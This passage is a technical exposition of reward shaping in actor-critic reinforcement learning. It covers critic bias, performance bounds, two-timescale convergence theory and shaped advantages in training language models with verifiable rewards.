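A higher λ helps here because an action's advantage then includes part of the later penalty, which reduces the benefit of delay. For any λ, a penalty g on "go" has the same effect on the choice as a looping bonus of g(1−γλ). With g = 0.2, the equivalent bonus falls below the threshold of 0.1 once λ exceeds 0.556, and the actor goes at once. The best λ therefore depends on whether the shaping term is a repeated bonus, whose harm a low λ limits, or a penalty the agent can only postpone, whose harm a high λ limits.

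A true-reward critic can also produce two stable outcomes for the same task. Suppose "stay" gives a true reward of 0.1 and returns to the same state, and "leave" gives none and ends the episode. Staying forever is worth 1. The designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for leaving, which is too small to change the best policy under r + F.

If q is the probability of leaving, the true value of staying for another step is 0.1/(1 − 0.9(1−q)). This is 1 for a policy that always stays and 0.1 for one that always leaves, because that policy would leave at the next step. At λ = 0 the bonus of 0.5 lies between these values. The actor learns to stay if q starts below one ninth, and its true return rises to 1, but if q starts higher, it learns to leave and its true return falls to 0. At exactly one ninth the two actions are equally good, so the policy is stationary, but any small change moves it towards always staying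 or always leaving.

An actor that starts by giving the two actions equal probability therefore learns to always leave and earns no true reward. A shaped-reward critic would prevent this. Even under a policy that always leaves, it values the state at 0.5, so staying once more is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, more than the 0.5 from leaving. With a true-reward critic, always leaving is stable for every λ below 0.889.

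Gupta and colleagues call an auxiliary reward misspecified if a policy that is optimal with it may not be optimal for the original reward alone. By this definition, neither the penalty for going nor the bonus for leaving is misspecified. The test is sound for an agent that optimises r + F, but a designer who uses a true-reward critic also has to check where the actor settles.

### How much true return the actor can lose

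The performance difference lemma gives a limit on the loss at λ = 0. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any two policies, here an optimal policy π* and the actor's policy π,

J_r(π*) − J_r(π) = Σ_s d^{π*}(s) Σ_a π*(a|s) A_r(s,a)

The lemma uses the advantages of π with the state weights of π*. The proof starts with the rewards that π* earns and adds γV_r(s′) − V_r(s) at each step, where V_r is the value function of π. These additions telescope to −V_r at the starting state, which averages to −J_r(π). Each step's reward plus its addition is a TD error, which averages to the advantage A_r.

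*Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) rewrites the inner sum in a more convenient form. Since A_r is Q_r minus the average of Q_r under π,

J_r(π*) − J_r(π) = Σ_s d^{π*}(s) Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q_r(s,a)

Suppose the equilibrium condition holds in every state, so that π uses only actions with the highest Q_r + F̄, where F̄(s,a) is the expected shaping term for the current step. No other policy can then have a higher average of Q_r + F̄ in any state:

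Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π(a|s)] [Q_r(s,a) + F̄(s,a)] ≤ 0

Moving the shaping part to the other side gives

Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q_r(s,a) ≤ Σ_a [π(a|s) − π*(a|s)] F̄(s,a) ≤ span(F)

Here span(F) is the largest difference in F̄ between two actions in the same state. The weights d^{π*}(s) add up to at most 1/(1−γ), so

J_r(π*) − J_r(π) ≤ span(F)/(1−γ)

The condition must hold even in states that the actor never visits. Suppose a delivery robot always turns right, and would throw the parcel away if it entered the left room. Turning left is then worth nothing, so the robot meets the condition at the junction and in the right room. It loses 1.8 compared with the best policy, even though there is no shaping. The bound doesn't apply because the robot's policy fails the condition in the left room.

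A softmax policy visits every state it can reach, but it may visit some too rarely to learn from them. In Kakade and Langford's two-state example, an ordinary policy gradient improved the policy in one state, which made the agent stay there. The share of time it spent in the other state fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward then hardly changed for a very long time. They also show that a bound covering only the states the agent visits can be corrected by multiplying it by the largest ratio of d^{π*}(s) to d^π(s). This ratio is infinite if the optimal policy visits a state that the agent never does.

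The same proof covers other values of λ, with B_λ in place of F̄, but the bound is weaker because B_λ can sum many shaping terms. If R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible shaping terms, counting those after an episode ends as zero, the bound becomes R/((1−γ)(1−γλ)).

#### Comparison with the optimum of r + F

A policy π′ that is optimal under r + F has a similar guarantee. Its shaped return is at least that of π*, so any true return it gives up must come back as shaping:

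J_r(π*) − J_r(π′) ≤ J_F(π′) − J_F(π*) ≤ R/(1−γ)

Pham and colleagues use this argument for their bonus, whose absolute value is at most 2βm, where β scales the bonus and m is the average size of the task reward per step. The true-return loss is then at most 4βm/(1−γ), which is 200m when β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. This bound is too loose to predict how the bonus affected scores in their ten-game Atari comparison. An agent with β = 0.5 and a bonus that never decayed had a median score of 154.9% of the human level, against 152.6% for the same agent without the bonus. At β = 2, with the usual decay, the score fell to 99.5%.

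The true-reward bound at λ = 0 and the bound for the optimum of r + F have nearly the same form, and both are tight in the worst case. For example, in an endless task with a single state, one action gives a true reward of 1 per step, and the other gives 0.9 plus a shaping bonus of 0.11. Both critics lead the actor to the second action, which loses 0.1 of true reward per step. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted loss is 1, and both bounds are 1.1.

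The bound for the true-reward critic is tighter than the bound for the optimum of r + F when the best policy finishes quickly. The true-reward proof sums over the states that the optimal policy visits, so the factor 1/(1−γ) can be replaced by the discounted length of an optimal episode. In the loop task that length is 1, so the actor can lose at most 0.2. A policy that is optimal for r + F has no such limit, because it can keep collecting bonuses long after the best policy would finish. The next table compares the four examples at γ = 0.9, with the true-reward critic at λ = 0.

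| Shaping term | Best true return | Return with shaped-reward critic | Return with true-reward critic | Maximum loss, shaped-reward critic | Maximum loss, true-reward critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.2 for looping | 1 | 0 | 0.889 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Penalty of 0.2 for going | 1 | 1 | 0.889 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for leaving | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus of 0.11 for the worse action at every step | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

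A true-reward critic therefore protects best against repeated bonuses that keep an agent from finishing a short task, but it does not protect against shaping that encourages the agent to leave a task that should continue. Potential-based shaping reverses the usual ranking, because the optimum of r + F loses no true return, while the actor in the two-path problem loses half of its true return at λ = 0.

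### When the bias helps

The loss bounds concern the end of training. Whether shaping helps at a particular moment depends on the angle between the bias and the true gradient. Write g for ∇J_r and b for the bias. A small step of size η along g + b changes the true return by approximately

η(‖g‖² + g·b)

Without shaping the change would be η‖g‖², so the sign of the inner product g·b determines whether the bias helps:

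- If g·b is positive, the step raises the true return faster than an unshaped step of the same η.
- If g·b is negative but smaller in size than ‖g‖², the true return still rises, but more slowly.
- If g·b is more negative than −‖g‖², the step lowers the true return.

In the loop task with a bonus of 0.2, the bias always favours looping, so the inner product is negative throughout training. At p = 0.1 and λ = 0, the bonus reduces the advantage of "go" over "loop" from its true value of 0.53 to 0.33, so the actor still improves, but at 62% of its unshaped speed. At p = 0.5 the true advantage is only 0.18, so the bonus reverses the update and the true return falls. In the simplified bicycle task at λ = 0, the bias favours the move towards the goal at every position, and the inner product is positive.

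Whether the bias agrees with the true policy gradient can change during training. Suppose a robot passes two junctions that its policy can't tell apart. It earns a reward of 1 only if it turns left at the first and right at the second, and there is no discounting. If it turns left with probability p at each junction, its true return is p(1−p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Suppose also that shaping adds a bonus of 0.1 for every left turn, and that λ = 0. If the robot starts at p = 0.1, the bias pushes p towards the optimum until p reaches 0.5 and away from it afterwards. The robot settles at p = 0.6, where its true return is 0.24 instead of 0.25.

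The same change of sign can occur outside this example. At a stationary point, g + b = 0, so b = −g and the inner product is −‖g‖². Unless the true gradient is also zero there, the bias opposes it by the end of training, however much it helped at the start.

The sign also depends on the update rule. The earlier criterion from Pham and colleagues averages f(s,a)A_r(s,a) over the policy's own states and actions, which is correct for an update that multiplies action probabilities by an exponential. For an ordinary gradient step on a softmax table, the state and action weights in that average must be squared. Shaping that helps in rarely visited states and does harm in common ones can therefore meet the earlier criterion but fail the one with squared weights.

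Normalising the advantages can make a simple estimate of the sign of the update's effect useless. Pham and colleagues compared such an estimate with the exact effect in 800 random decision problems. When they normalised the shaped and unshaped advantages separately, the two signs agreed in only 50.4% of cases, which is about chance.

In controlled tests by Pham and colleagues, the effect depended strongly on the timing of the credit. In one ten-step task, the first action determines success, but later actions carry information about which first action was good. After 20 updates, the agent succeeded 85.8% of the time without shaping. Success rose to 98.3% when the bonus was added before GAE, so that later bonuses reached the first action, but fell to 10.2% when the bonus was applied only at the first step. When they corrupted 75% of the ranking that identified good episodes, adding the bonus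 before GAE reduced success to 5.3%.

On Atari, they used a checkpoint from halfway through training to estimate whether the actions favoured by the bonus had positive advantages under the task reward. They left out one game whose scoring scale distorted the comparison. In all seven remaining games where the bonus changed the score by more than five percentage points, the sign of the estimate matched the direction of the change. They made this comparison after the runs, so it isn't a test on new games. Their critic also learned the shaped reward, so the result supports using alignment to predict the effect of shaping but doesn't measure the bias that a true-reward critic leaves.

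## What two-timescale convergence theory guarantees

The equilibria in the loop and delivery tasks assume that the critic has already learned the value of the current policy, but in practice the critic is still learning while the policy changes. Two-timescale theory gives conditions under which the actor eventually behaves as if the critic had finished learning. Most of the argument still holds when the advantage includes shaping rewards, but its conclusion about where the actor ends up is weaker.

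### Step sizes, a frozen policy and a differential equation

At step t, the critic multiplies its update by a step size α_t and the actor multiplies its own by β_t. Bhatnagar and colleagues impose three standard conditions:

- Each sequence of step sizes adds up to infinity, so learning can't stall before it reaches its destination.
- The squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the sampling noise averages out.
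- The ratio β_t/α_t goes to zero, so the critic learns faster than the actor.

The last ratio in the printed formula is inverted, but the next sentence correctly describes the critic as the faster learner. Step sizes of 1/t^0.6 for the critic and 1/t for the actor meet all three conditions. After a million steps, the actor's step size is about 1/250 of the critic's.

The policy barely changes while the critic learns, so the first part of the proof treats the policy as fixed. The critic is linear, so it estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of fixed features. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that, under a fixed policy, the weights converge with probability one to the only point where the TD error times the features averages to zero. Their agents maximise average reward per step, so values are defined only up to a constant. The solution is unique only if the features are linearly independent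 and no weighted sum of them is a nonzero constant across states. A true-reward critic never receives the shaping reward F, so this part of the proof applies unchanged when the actor's advantage includes F.

The second part of the proof treats the critic as already converged. As the actor's steps shrink, its parameters follow the solution of an ordinary differential equation, whose right-hand side is the actor's average update. With a true-reward critic and a shaped advantage, the equation is

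dθ/dt = ∇J_r(θ) + c(θ) + b(θ)

Here c is the bias from the critic's approximation error and b is the bias from B_λ. Time in this equation is the sum of the actor's step sizes so far.

The algorithm also moves θ back whenever it leaves a chosen bounded region. Bhatnagar and colleagues could not prove that θ stays bounded without this projection, although it did in their experiments. The projection matters for softmax policies, whose parameters grow without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. The projection stops them at the edge of the region, where the policy is nearly deterministic.

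### The approximation error, isolated

Let v(s) be the converged critic's value for state s. Let v̄(s) be its one-step look-ahead: the policy's expected reward in s, minus the average reward J, plus the critic's expected value for the next state. Lemma 4 of Bhatnagar and colleagues gives the average of the TD error times the score ψ:

E[δψ] = ∇J + Σ_s d(s)[∇v̄(s) − ∇v(s)]

In this setting, d(s) is the long-run fraction of time the policy spends in s. The proof applies the product rule to v̄(s), which gives three terms: the average update, −∇J, and the gradient of the next state's critic value. If the current state is drawn from d, the next state also has distribution d, so the third term averages to Σ_s d(s)∇v(s). Rearranging gives the lemma, and the sum on its right-hand side is c.

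Bhatnagar and colleagues also show that v̄(s) − v(s) averages to zero over d. This is true for every policy, so differentiating it with respect to θ gives another form of the error:

c = −Σ_s ∇d(s)[v̄(s) − v(s)]

The error is therefore large when the critic disagrees with its own look-ahead in states whose frequency depends strongly on the policy.

Suppose the critic's error in state s is e(s). Then v̄(s) − v(s) equals E[e(s′)|s] − e(s). Potential-based shaping without discounting is F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and at λ = 0 the same steps give its bias:

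b = −Σ_s ∇d(s)(E[Φ(s′)|s] − Φ(s))

This is the formula for c with Φ in place of e. Better features reduce e, and a critic with a separate value for every state can remove it, but neither changes Φ, which the designer chose.

Training the critic can make the advantage estimate worse. Suppose the designer's potential Φ equals V_r for the current policy. An untrained critic that outputs zero everywhere gives a shaped TD error of r + γV_r(s′) − V_r(s), which is the correct TD error for the true reward. As the critic learns V_r, the shaped TD error approaches r + 2γV_r(s′) − 2V_r(s), as if the critic valued every state at 2V_r. The critic that would remove the bias is V_r − Φ, which is zero here, so training on the true reward moves the critic away from it.

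### The neighbourhood in the convergence theorem

Theorem 1 of Bhatnagar and colleagues establishes that for every distance ε there is a limit δ on the approximation error such that, if the length of c stays below δ for all the policies in the run, θ converges with probability one to the set of points within ε of a local maximum of J. (The original theorem uses costs, so it refers to minima.) With shaping, the same condition would apply to the length of c + b.

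The distance ε is between parameters, not returns. The theorem shows that a suitable δ exists but gives no formula for it, so a designer can't use the theorem to check whether a shaping term is small enough. If the bias exceeds δ, the guarantee does not apply. Even when it does apply, θ may keep moving within the neighbourhood, and the maximum may be only local. Bhatnagar and colleagues say the most important extension of their work would be a measure of the final policy's quality. They prove the same guarantee, with the same condition on c, for three algorithms that use natural gradients.

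Such a guarantee can end abruptly. In the two-path problem, the bias doesn't change the final policy when λ is just above 2/3, but the actor learns the worse path when λ is just below it.

In principle, the actor could also remain at an unstable stationary policy. Bhatnagar and colleagues cite results showing that noise prevents this if it acts in enough directions. In the task with a bonus for leaving, noise near the unstable policy can determine whether the actor learns to always stay or always leave.

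### A bound on the true gradient

Xiao and colleagues proved a guarantee for actor-critic methods that already include shaping. Their Theorem 1 concerns limit points of their one-step algorithm, whose critic learns the shaped reward. It assumes a linear critic, a bounded score and an actor that learns more slowly than the critic. At any limit point θ*,

‖∇J_r(θ*)‖ ≤ C ‖V_c − V_{r+F}‖

where V_c is the converged critic, V_{r+F} is the correct value function for the shaped reward, and the norm on the right is a root-mean-square average over the states that the policy visits. The constant C depends on the largest possible score.

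The proof compares two expressions. At a limit point, the average update is zero, and this update contains γV_c(s′). The true gradient has the same form but contains γV_{r+F}(s′), provided the algorithm makes the correction that action-dependent potentials need. Subtracting one from the other gives

∇J_r(θ*) = γE[ψ(V_{r+F}(s′) − V_c(s′))]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound. If the critic can represent the shaped values exactly, the bound is zero and every limit point is a stationary point of J_r.

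Now replace the critic with one that learns r. For a state potential, V_{r+F} = V_r − Φ, so a perfect true-reward critic has an error of exactly Φ. The theorem's bound becomes C‖Φ‖, and the equation in its proof becomes

∇J_r(θ*) = −γE[ψΦ(s′)]

The right-hand side is −b at λ = 0. As the features get richer, a shaped-reward critic's error falls towards zero, while a true-reward critic's error tends to ‖Φ‖. For look-ahead advice with the correction, the latter limit is instead the size of Φ̄, the average potential of the policy's actions in each state. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to Φ leaves the average update unchanged, so only the variation in Φ between states affects it.

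Even a small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. In the two-path problem at λ = 0, let q be the probability that the actor takes the better path, b. The actor's lost return is 0.9(1−q), and the gradient for the parameter that favours b is 0.9q(1−q). As q goes to zero, the gradient vanishes while the lost return rises to 0.9. The actor can therefore satisfy any bound on the gradient, including that of Xiao and colleagues, while its policy approaches the worst possible one.

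### Why the combined update need not be a gradient

At λ = 0, the shaping bias has a simple form. Let F^π(s) be the average shaping term over the policy's actions in state s. Since F doesn't depend on θ,

b = Σ_s d^π(s)∇F^π(s)

The gradient of a real objective would also include Σ_s F^π(s)∇d^π(s), the effect of the policy on which states the agent visits. In the policy gradient theorem, the later rewards in Q^π account for this effect. At λ = 0 the actor receives no later shaping terms, so the update treats the state distribution as fixed.

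This omission explains why the update in the earlier photograph example is not a gradient. There, θ sets the probability that the robot turns right, and φ the probability that it photographs the parcel. Let the bonus be 1, with γ = 0.9, λ = 0 and both probabilities at one half. The Jacobian of the full update (the matrix of derivatives of each component), true reward included, is then

| | Derivative with respect to θ | Derivative with respect to φ |
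|---|---|---|
| Update to θ | 0 | 0 |
| Update to φ | 0.056 | 0 |

Raising θ brings the robot into the right room more often, which strengthens the update to φ. But raising φ doesn't make turning right more attractive, because the turn receives no credit for the later photograph. For any λ, the two off-diagonal entries of the update's Jacobian differ by 0.056(1−λ), whereas a gradient's Jacobian is symmetric.

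Nota's 2019 counterexample has the same two decisions, with γ in place of λ. The update's Jacobian is asymmetric at every setting of the parameters, so the update isn't the gradient of any function, even over a small region. The cause is again that the usual update equals a weighted sum of ∇V over states and leaves out the derivative of the weights.

In the paper's worst-case example, one parameter sets the probability p of action 1 in every state, and γ is zero. The starting state contributes 2p(1−p) to the update, and a later state contributes −4p(1−p). The sum is always negative, so the actor learns to choose action 2 every time. Its total reward is then −99, compared with +99 for always choosing action 1.

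These results remove a guarantee, but training may still succeed. An update can raise an objective without being its gradient. TD learning generally doesn't follow a gradient, yet with linear features and a fixed policy it converges to a unique solution. The theorem also doesn't cover natural gradients, replayed data or entropy bonuses. An update that isn't a gradient in general may still be one in particular tasks, such as those with one-step episodes.

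### Lost guarantees: steady ascent and no cycles

If the actor follows the exact gradient, J_r rises along the path of the differential equation at the rate ‖∇J_r‖². This makes J_r a Lyapunov function and means the policy cannot cycle. Bhatnagar and colleagues could not find a Lyapunov function for actors whose critics have approximation errors, and they say this makes the stable outcomes hard to characterise. Shaping with a true-reward critic raises the same difficulty even if the critic is perfect.

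A weaker guarantee still holds if the length of c + b never exceeds B. By the definition of the inner product, J_r then rises at a rate of at least ‖∇J_r‖(‖∇J_r‖ − B). While the gradient is longer than B by some fixed margin, the return rises at least at some fixed rate, which can't continue forever because returns are bounded. The actor must therefore keep coming back to policies whose gradient is no longer than about B. Between these visits, its return may fall.

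Konda and Tsitsiklis proved a similar guarantee for their algorithm, according to Bhatnagar and colleagues. For any ε > 0, training the critic with λ close enough to 1 ensures that the gradient's norm falls below ε infinitely often. Raising λ reduces the critic's error but doesn't change the bias from shaping rewards in the actor's advantage, because λ is a parameter of the critic's training.

Cycles can occur. Suppose a robot must switch a lamp on or off and point a camera up or down. Half of the episodes start with the lamp and half with the camera, and the policy's input for the second choice doesn't include the first choice. The true reward is the same whatever the robot does. When the camera comes second, pointing it up gets a shaping reward of +1 if the lamp is on and −1 if it is off. When the lamp comes second, switching it on gets a shaping reward of −1 if the camera is up and +1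 if it is down. All other choices get no shaping reward.

Let x be the probability of pointing the camera up and y the probability of switching the lamp on, each with its own parameter. At λ = 0, the average updates are

dθ_x/dt = ½γ x(1−x)(2y−1)
dθ_y/dt = −½γ y(1−y)(2x−1)

If the lamp is usually on, the camera learns to point up. Once the camera usually points up, the lamp learns to stay off. The camera then learns to point down, and so on. Along any solution of these equations, 1/(x(1−x)) + 1/(y(1−y)) is constant, so the policy moves around a closed loop forever unless both probabilities start at exactly one half. Smaller steps or a better critic would not change this.

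An actor that followed the gradient of J_{r+F} would learn to keep the lamp on and the camera down instead of cycling, because the expected shaped return is ½γ(y − x) plus a constant. The cycling comes from the low λ, which gives the first choice in each episode no credit for the bonus it makes possible. The same calculation gives closed loops for every λ below one half.

### What practice with mismatched discounts suggests

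Besides the bias from shaping, common code has a bias from omitting the factor γ^t. Nota reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, and found that all of them omit it. Only one of the eight papers mentions the omission, and two make false claims about the gradient.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, investigated why such code works well anyway. They note that what the usual update optimises is still an open question. In simulated robot tasks, they trained PPO with one-step advantages and critic discount factors from 0.95 to 1. They judged performance by undiscounted reward, for which a factor of 1 is correct in theory. The best factor was always below 1, and a factor of 1 usually reduced performance.

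Part of the explanation is that discounting reduces the variance from distant rewards. To isolate this effect, Zhang and colleagues gave the critic additional sampled transitions from each state, which should reduce noise. With a discount of 1, the extra transitions significantly worsened performance in four of six tasks. They conclude that long-horizon values are also harder for a network to represent, so a biased critic can be easier to learn well.

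They propose that omitting γ^t, although it biases the update, helps the network learn useful features from later parts of an episode. They also designed tasks in which the reward changes sign after a certain time, so that later experience is misleading, and the unbiased update did better on those tasks.

The same could be true of a true-reward critic. Its values may be easier to learn when F is complicated, because its target doesn't include F. However, the discounting bias is easier for a designer to remove than the shaping bias. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) bounds the bias relative to undiscounted return by a constant times 1 − γ, so raising γ towards 1 shrinks it towards zero. Raising γ does not remove the shaping bias, and at λ = 0 it leaves an ordinary bonus at full strength.

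### Finite-time bounds and their error floor

The theorems so far describe what happens after unlimited training. Finite-time results also bound the number of samples an algorithm needs. Xu, Wang and Liang (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved the first such bounds for two-timescale methods. With actor steps of size t^(−3/5) and critic steps of size t^(−2/5), the expected squared length of the gradient falls to ε plus a constant after about ε^(−2.5) samples, ignoring logarithms. Their proof bounds how far the critic lags behind its moving target, then adds that lag to the actor's error.

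The constant in the bound is an error floor, which more samples can't reduce. For the ordinary gradient, the floor comes from a penalty on large critic weights. The penalty makes the critic's solution unique, and Xu and colleagues can make it as small as they like. The natural-gradient version approaches the best policy after about ε^(−4) samples, and its floor also depends on how well the score components can represent the true advantage.

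Shaping adds a floor of its own. With an exact critic, an actor step of size β changes the return by about β(‖g‖² + g·b), where g is again ∇J_r. Since g·b is at least −½‖g‖² − ½‖b‖²,

average of ‖g‖² ≤ terms that vanish with training + largest ‖b‖²

At a stationary point with no approximation error, g equals −b, so the squared gradient is exactly ‖b‖² and the floor can't be lower in general. In the task with a looping bonus of 0.2, a one-parameter actor at λ = 0 settles where its squared gradient is about 0.01, and no number of samples would reduce it to 0.001.

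Later single-timescale algorithms, whose actor and critic step sizes shrink at the same rate, reduced the number of samples needed to reach a squared gradient of ε to about ε^(−2). Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, obtained the same order with two timescales. Their actor learns faster than the critic, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and the two step sizes differ only by a slowly growing logarithmic factor. They argue that separating the timescales guarantees long-run stability, whereas single-timescale methods have no such guarantee.

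Their bound for the actor measures the actor's own average update, not the gradient of the return. That update is also zero when a shaped actor has settled at a biased policy, so progress by this measure would not reveal the bias. Reversing the timescales doesn't move the stationary points, because in either order the average updates of both the actor and the critic must be zero.

The strongest recent bounds are on the return itself. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, point out that a bound of about ε^(−2) samples to reach a squared gradient of ε translates to ε^(−4) samples to reach a return within ε of the best. They prove that ε^(−2) samples are enough for the return too, matching the known lower bound for any algorithm. Their method uses a table of action values, a softmax policy, and a critic that combines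 momentum with a buffer of recent samples to reduce variance. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, prove a bound of the same order for the final policy of an algorithm that learns from another policy's data. They assume only that some policy can reach every state from every other.

Kumar and colleagues use an inequality that bounds the lost return by a constant times the length of the gradient. The constant contains 1/c_min, where c_min is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives to an optimal action. They argue that c_min stays above zero because training moves towards an optimal policy. Shaping can break this argument. In the two-path problem at low λ, the probability of taking the better path goes to zero, so c_min does too, and the inequality no longer limits the lost return. Momentum and a buffer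 would not help, because they reduce the critic's variance but don't change b.

*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2026) shows that in a single run, with high probability, the actor's parameters stay within a certain distance of the optimum θ* from some time onward. That distance includes a constant times √ε_app, where ε_app is the critic's largest approximation error. At λ = 0, potential-based shaping affects the actor in the same way as a critic error of Φ, so it would increase ε_app by up to the largest value of |Φ|. The simplified rate in the paper's abstract omits the √ε_app term, so the distance shrinks to zero, which is justified only if the critic's error is negligible.

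The theorem also assumes that the return is strongly concave in the parameters, which is rarely true of softmax policies. When it is true, and the curvature is at least m in every direction, a stationary point with g = −b lies within ‖b‖/m of the optimum, which limits the harm from shaping.

Panda and Bhatnagar tested the algorithm on three small tasks with ten runs each, and the distance to θ* fell steadily. But they had no formula for θ*, so they estimated it by running the same algorithm for much longer. An actor with a shaping bias could also pass this test, because it would approach its own long-run average.

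### Shaping that fades out

If a designer multiplies F by a coefficient k_t that shrinks to zero, the bias in the differential equation disappears over time, leaving ∇J_r + c. In the proof by Bhatnagar and colleagues, the critic's remaining lag behind its target vanishes in the same way and doesn't affect the limit. Any schedule that shrinks to zero is enough for this asymptotic argument.

Nota gives a more explicit template, based on a theorem by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. The theorem covers algorithms that follow the gradient plus an error, with step sizes that have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. If the error is at most proportional to the step size, the gradient converges to zero and every limit point is a stationary point of the objective. Nota applies this to discounting by raising γ towards 1 as the step size falls. For shaping with an exact critic and bounded b, the corresponding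 condition is that k_t is at most a constant times β_t. The theorem needs a smooth policy, which Nota acknowledges standard neural networks rarely provide.

For potential-based shaping, raising λ towards 1 has the same effect. The total weight on future potentials is γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ), which is at most γ(1−λ)/(1−γ). If 1 − λ shrinks in proportion to β_t, the bias is small enough for the same theorem to apply. The drawback is that full returns have higher variance.

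None of these results covers the path that the actor takes before the shaping fades. In the two-path problem at λ = 0, shaping changes the better path's lead from 0.9 to −1.8. Let the actor have one parameter θ, the log-odds of taking the better path. The average update then makes the quantity

2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)

change at exactly the rate of the lead. Every unit of training time with shaping therefore takes two units without shaping to undo.

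With a constant step size, an actor that trains with shaping for 1,000 steps needs about 2,000 more to return to its initial probabilities. With step sizes of 1/t, which meet the theorem's conditions, the shaped phase lowers the actor's probability of taking the better path only from 50% to about 10%, but the steps are by then so small that the actor doesn't return to 50% until about step three billion. The schedule k_t = 1/t avoids this problem because the sum of k_tβ_t is then finite, which limits the shaping's total effect.

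Temporary shaping can also change the final policy. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and, at the second, can't remember which way it turned at the first. Two right turns earn a reward of 2, two left turns earn 1, and mixed turns earn nothing. If the robot starts by turning right half the time at each junction, the true gradient leads to two right turns. A bonus of 1 for every left turn reverses the update at λ = 0. Once the probability of turning right falls below one third at both junctions, the true gradient also favours turning left. If the bonus is removed after that, the robot still learns to turn left both times and earns 1 instead of 2.

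Temporary shaping can also lead a robot to the better route, which is a good reason to use it. A robot that starts by turning right only 20% of the time would learn to turn left under the true reward alone. A temporary bonus of 1 for right turns raises that share above one third, after which the robot learns the better route without the bonus.

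## Bonuses and penalties added to the advantage in language-model training

In much recent work on shaped advantages, researchers train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model receives one reward for the whole answer, and many methods use it without bootstrapping, which removes the main source of bias in the earlier examples. But developers also add other terms, such as length penalties and rewards for individual steps. Some of these terms credit a step without counting its later consequences, and rescaling or clipping the advantages can greatly change the effect of the added terms.

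### From a checker's verdict to an advantage

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A checker compares the final result with a reference and gives a true reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Because the only reward is for the complete answer, one can also treat that answer as a single action.

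PPO uses a learned critic as its baseline, while other methods compare a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. According to *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026), if the model answers correctly with probability p, a correct answer's advantage is √((1−p)/p) and a wrong answer's is −√(p/(1−p)). When two of eight answers are correct, these are 1.73 and −0.58. When all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

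If developers add a penalty to each answer's reward before computing the group average used as a baseline, the baseline includes the penalty, as a shaped-reward critic's estimate would. If they add it to the finished advantage instead, the baseline covers only the true reward, as with a true-reward critic. For a term that scores the whole answer, both choices have nearly the same average effect, because the advantage contains the full return, as at λ = 1. Before any rescaling, the actor follows the gradient of J_{r+F} in both cases.

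When bonuses or penalties apply to single tokens or steps, the result depends on how much credit a token receives for later bonuses and penalties.

| Added term | Usual placement | Credit for later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | In the reward for the whole answer | Full |
| Process reward (a score for each step) | Summed over the current and later steps | Full |
| Progress reward | Added to the current step only | None |
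| KL penalty in the reward | Added to each token's reward | Full with full returns, less at lower λ |
| KL penalty in the loss | Differentiated at each token | None |
| Entropy bonus in the loss | Differentiated at each token | None |

*Stop Summation* (2025) uses the second arrangement with GRPO. It sums the process rewards from each step onwards, normalises them separately from the checker's reward, and adds the two results. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) puts process rewards into PPO with γ = λ = 1 and no bootstrapping at the end. The critic is then only a baseline, so which reward it has learned doesn't affect the average update.

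### Shaped advantages as surrogate rewards

Users often request several answers and keep one that works. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K answers is correct, which is 1 − (1−p)^K, where p is the probability that a single answer is correct. Its gradient is K(1−p)^(K−1) times the gradient of p, so training on it gives hard prompts most of the weight. At K = 4, the factor is 2.9 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time.

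Some methods follow this gradient directly, while others change GRPO's advantages by a hand-designed rule. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, showed that such rules also correspond to an objective. Suppose an algorithm gives the average score of the correct answers a weight ω₊ and subtracts the average score of the wrong answers with a weight ω₋. With a very large group, the average score is ∇p/p among correct answers and −∇p/(1−p) among wrong ones, so the update is

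[ω₊/p + ω₋/(1−p)] ∇p

If both weights depend only on p, the bracketed expression is a function of p and therefore the derivative of some function G(p). The algorithm performs gradient ascent on G, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues call a surrogate reward.

| Rule | Surrogate reward for one prompt |
|---|---|
| RLOO | p |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin(√p) |
| GRPO advantages multiplied by 1 − p | arcsin(√p) + √(p(1−p)) |
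| An earlier Pass@K rule for GRPO | (2/K) arcsin(√Pass@K) |

The argument works because a whole answer is one decision with two outcomes. The update always points along ∇p, and any continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another function. Multi-step training generally has no single p, because each partial answer has its own probability of success, and earlier tokens determine how often the model reaches it. If the weights vary from token to token, the update may not be the gradient of any function, as in the photograph example. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave token-level shaping as an open question.

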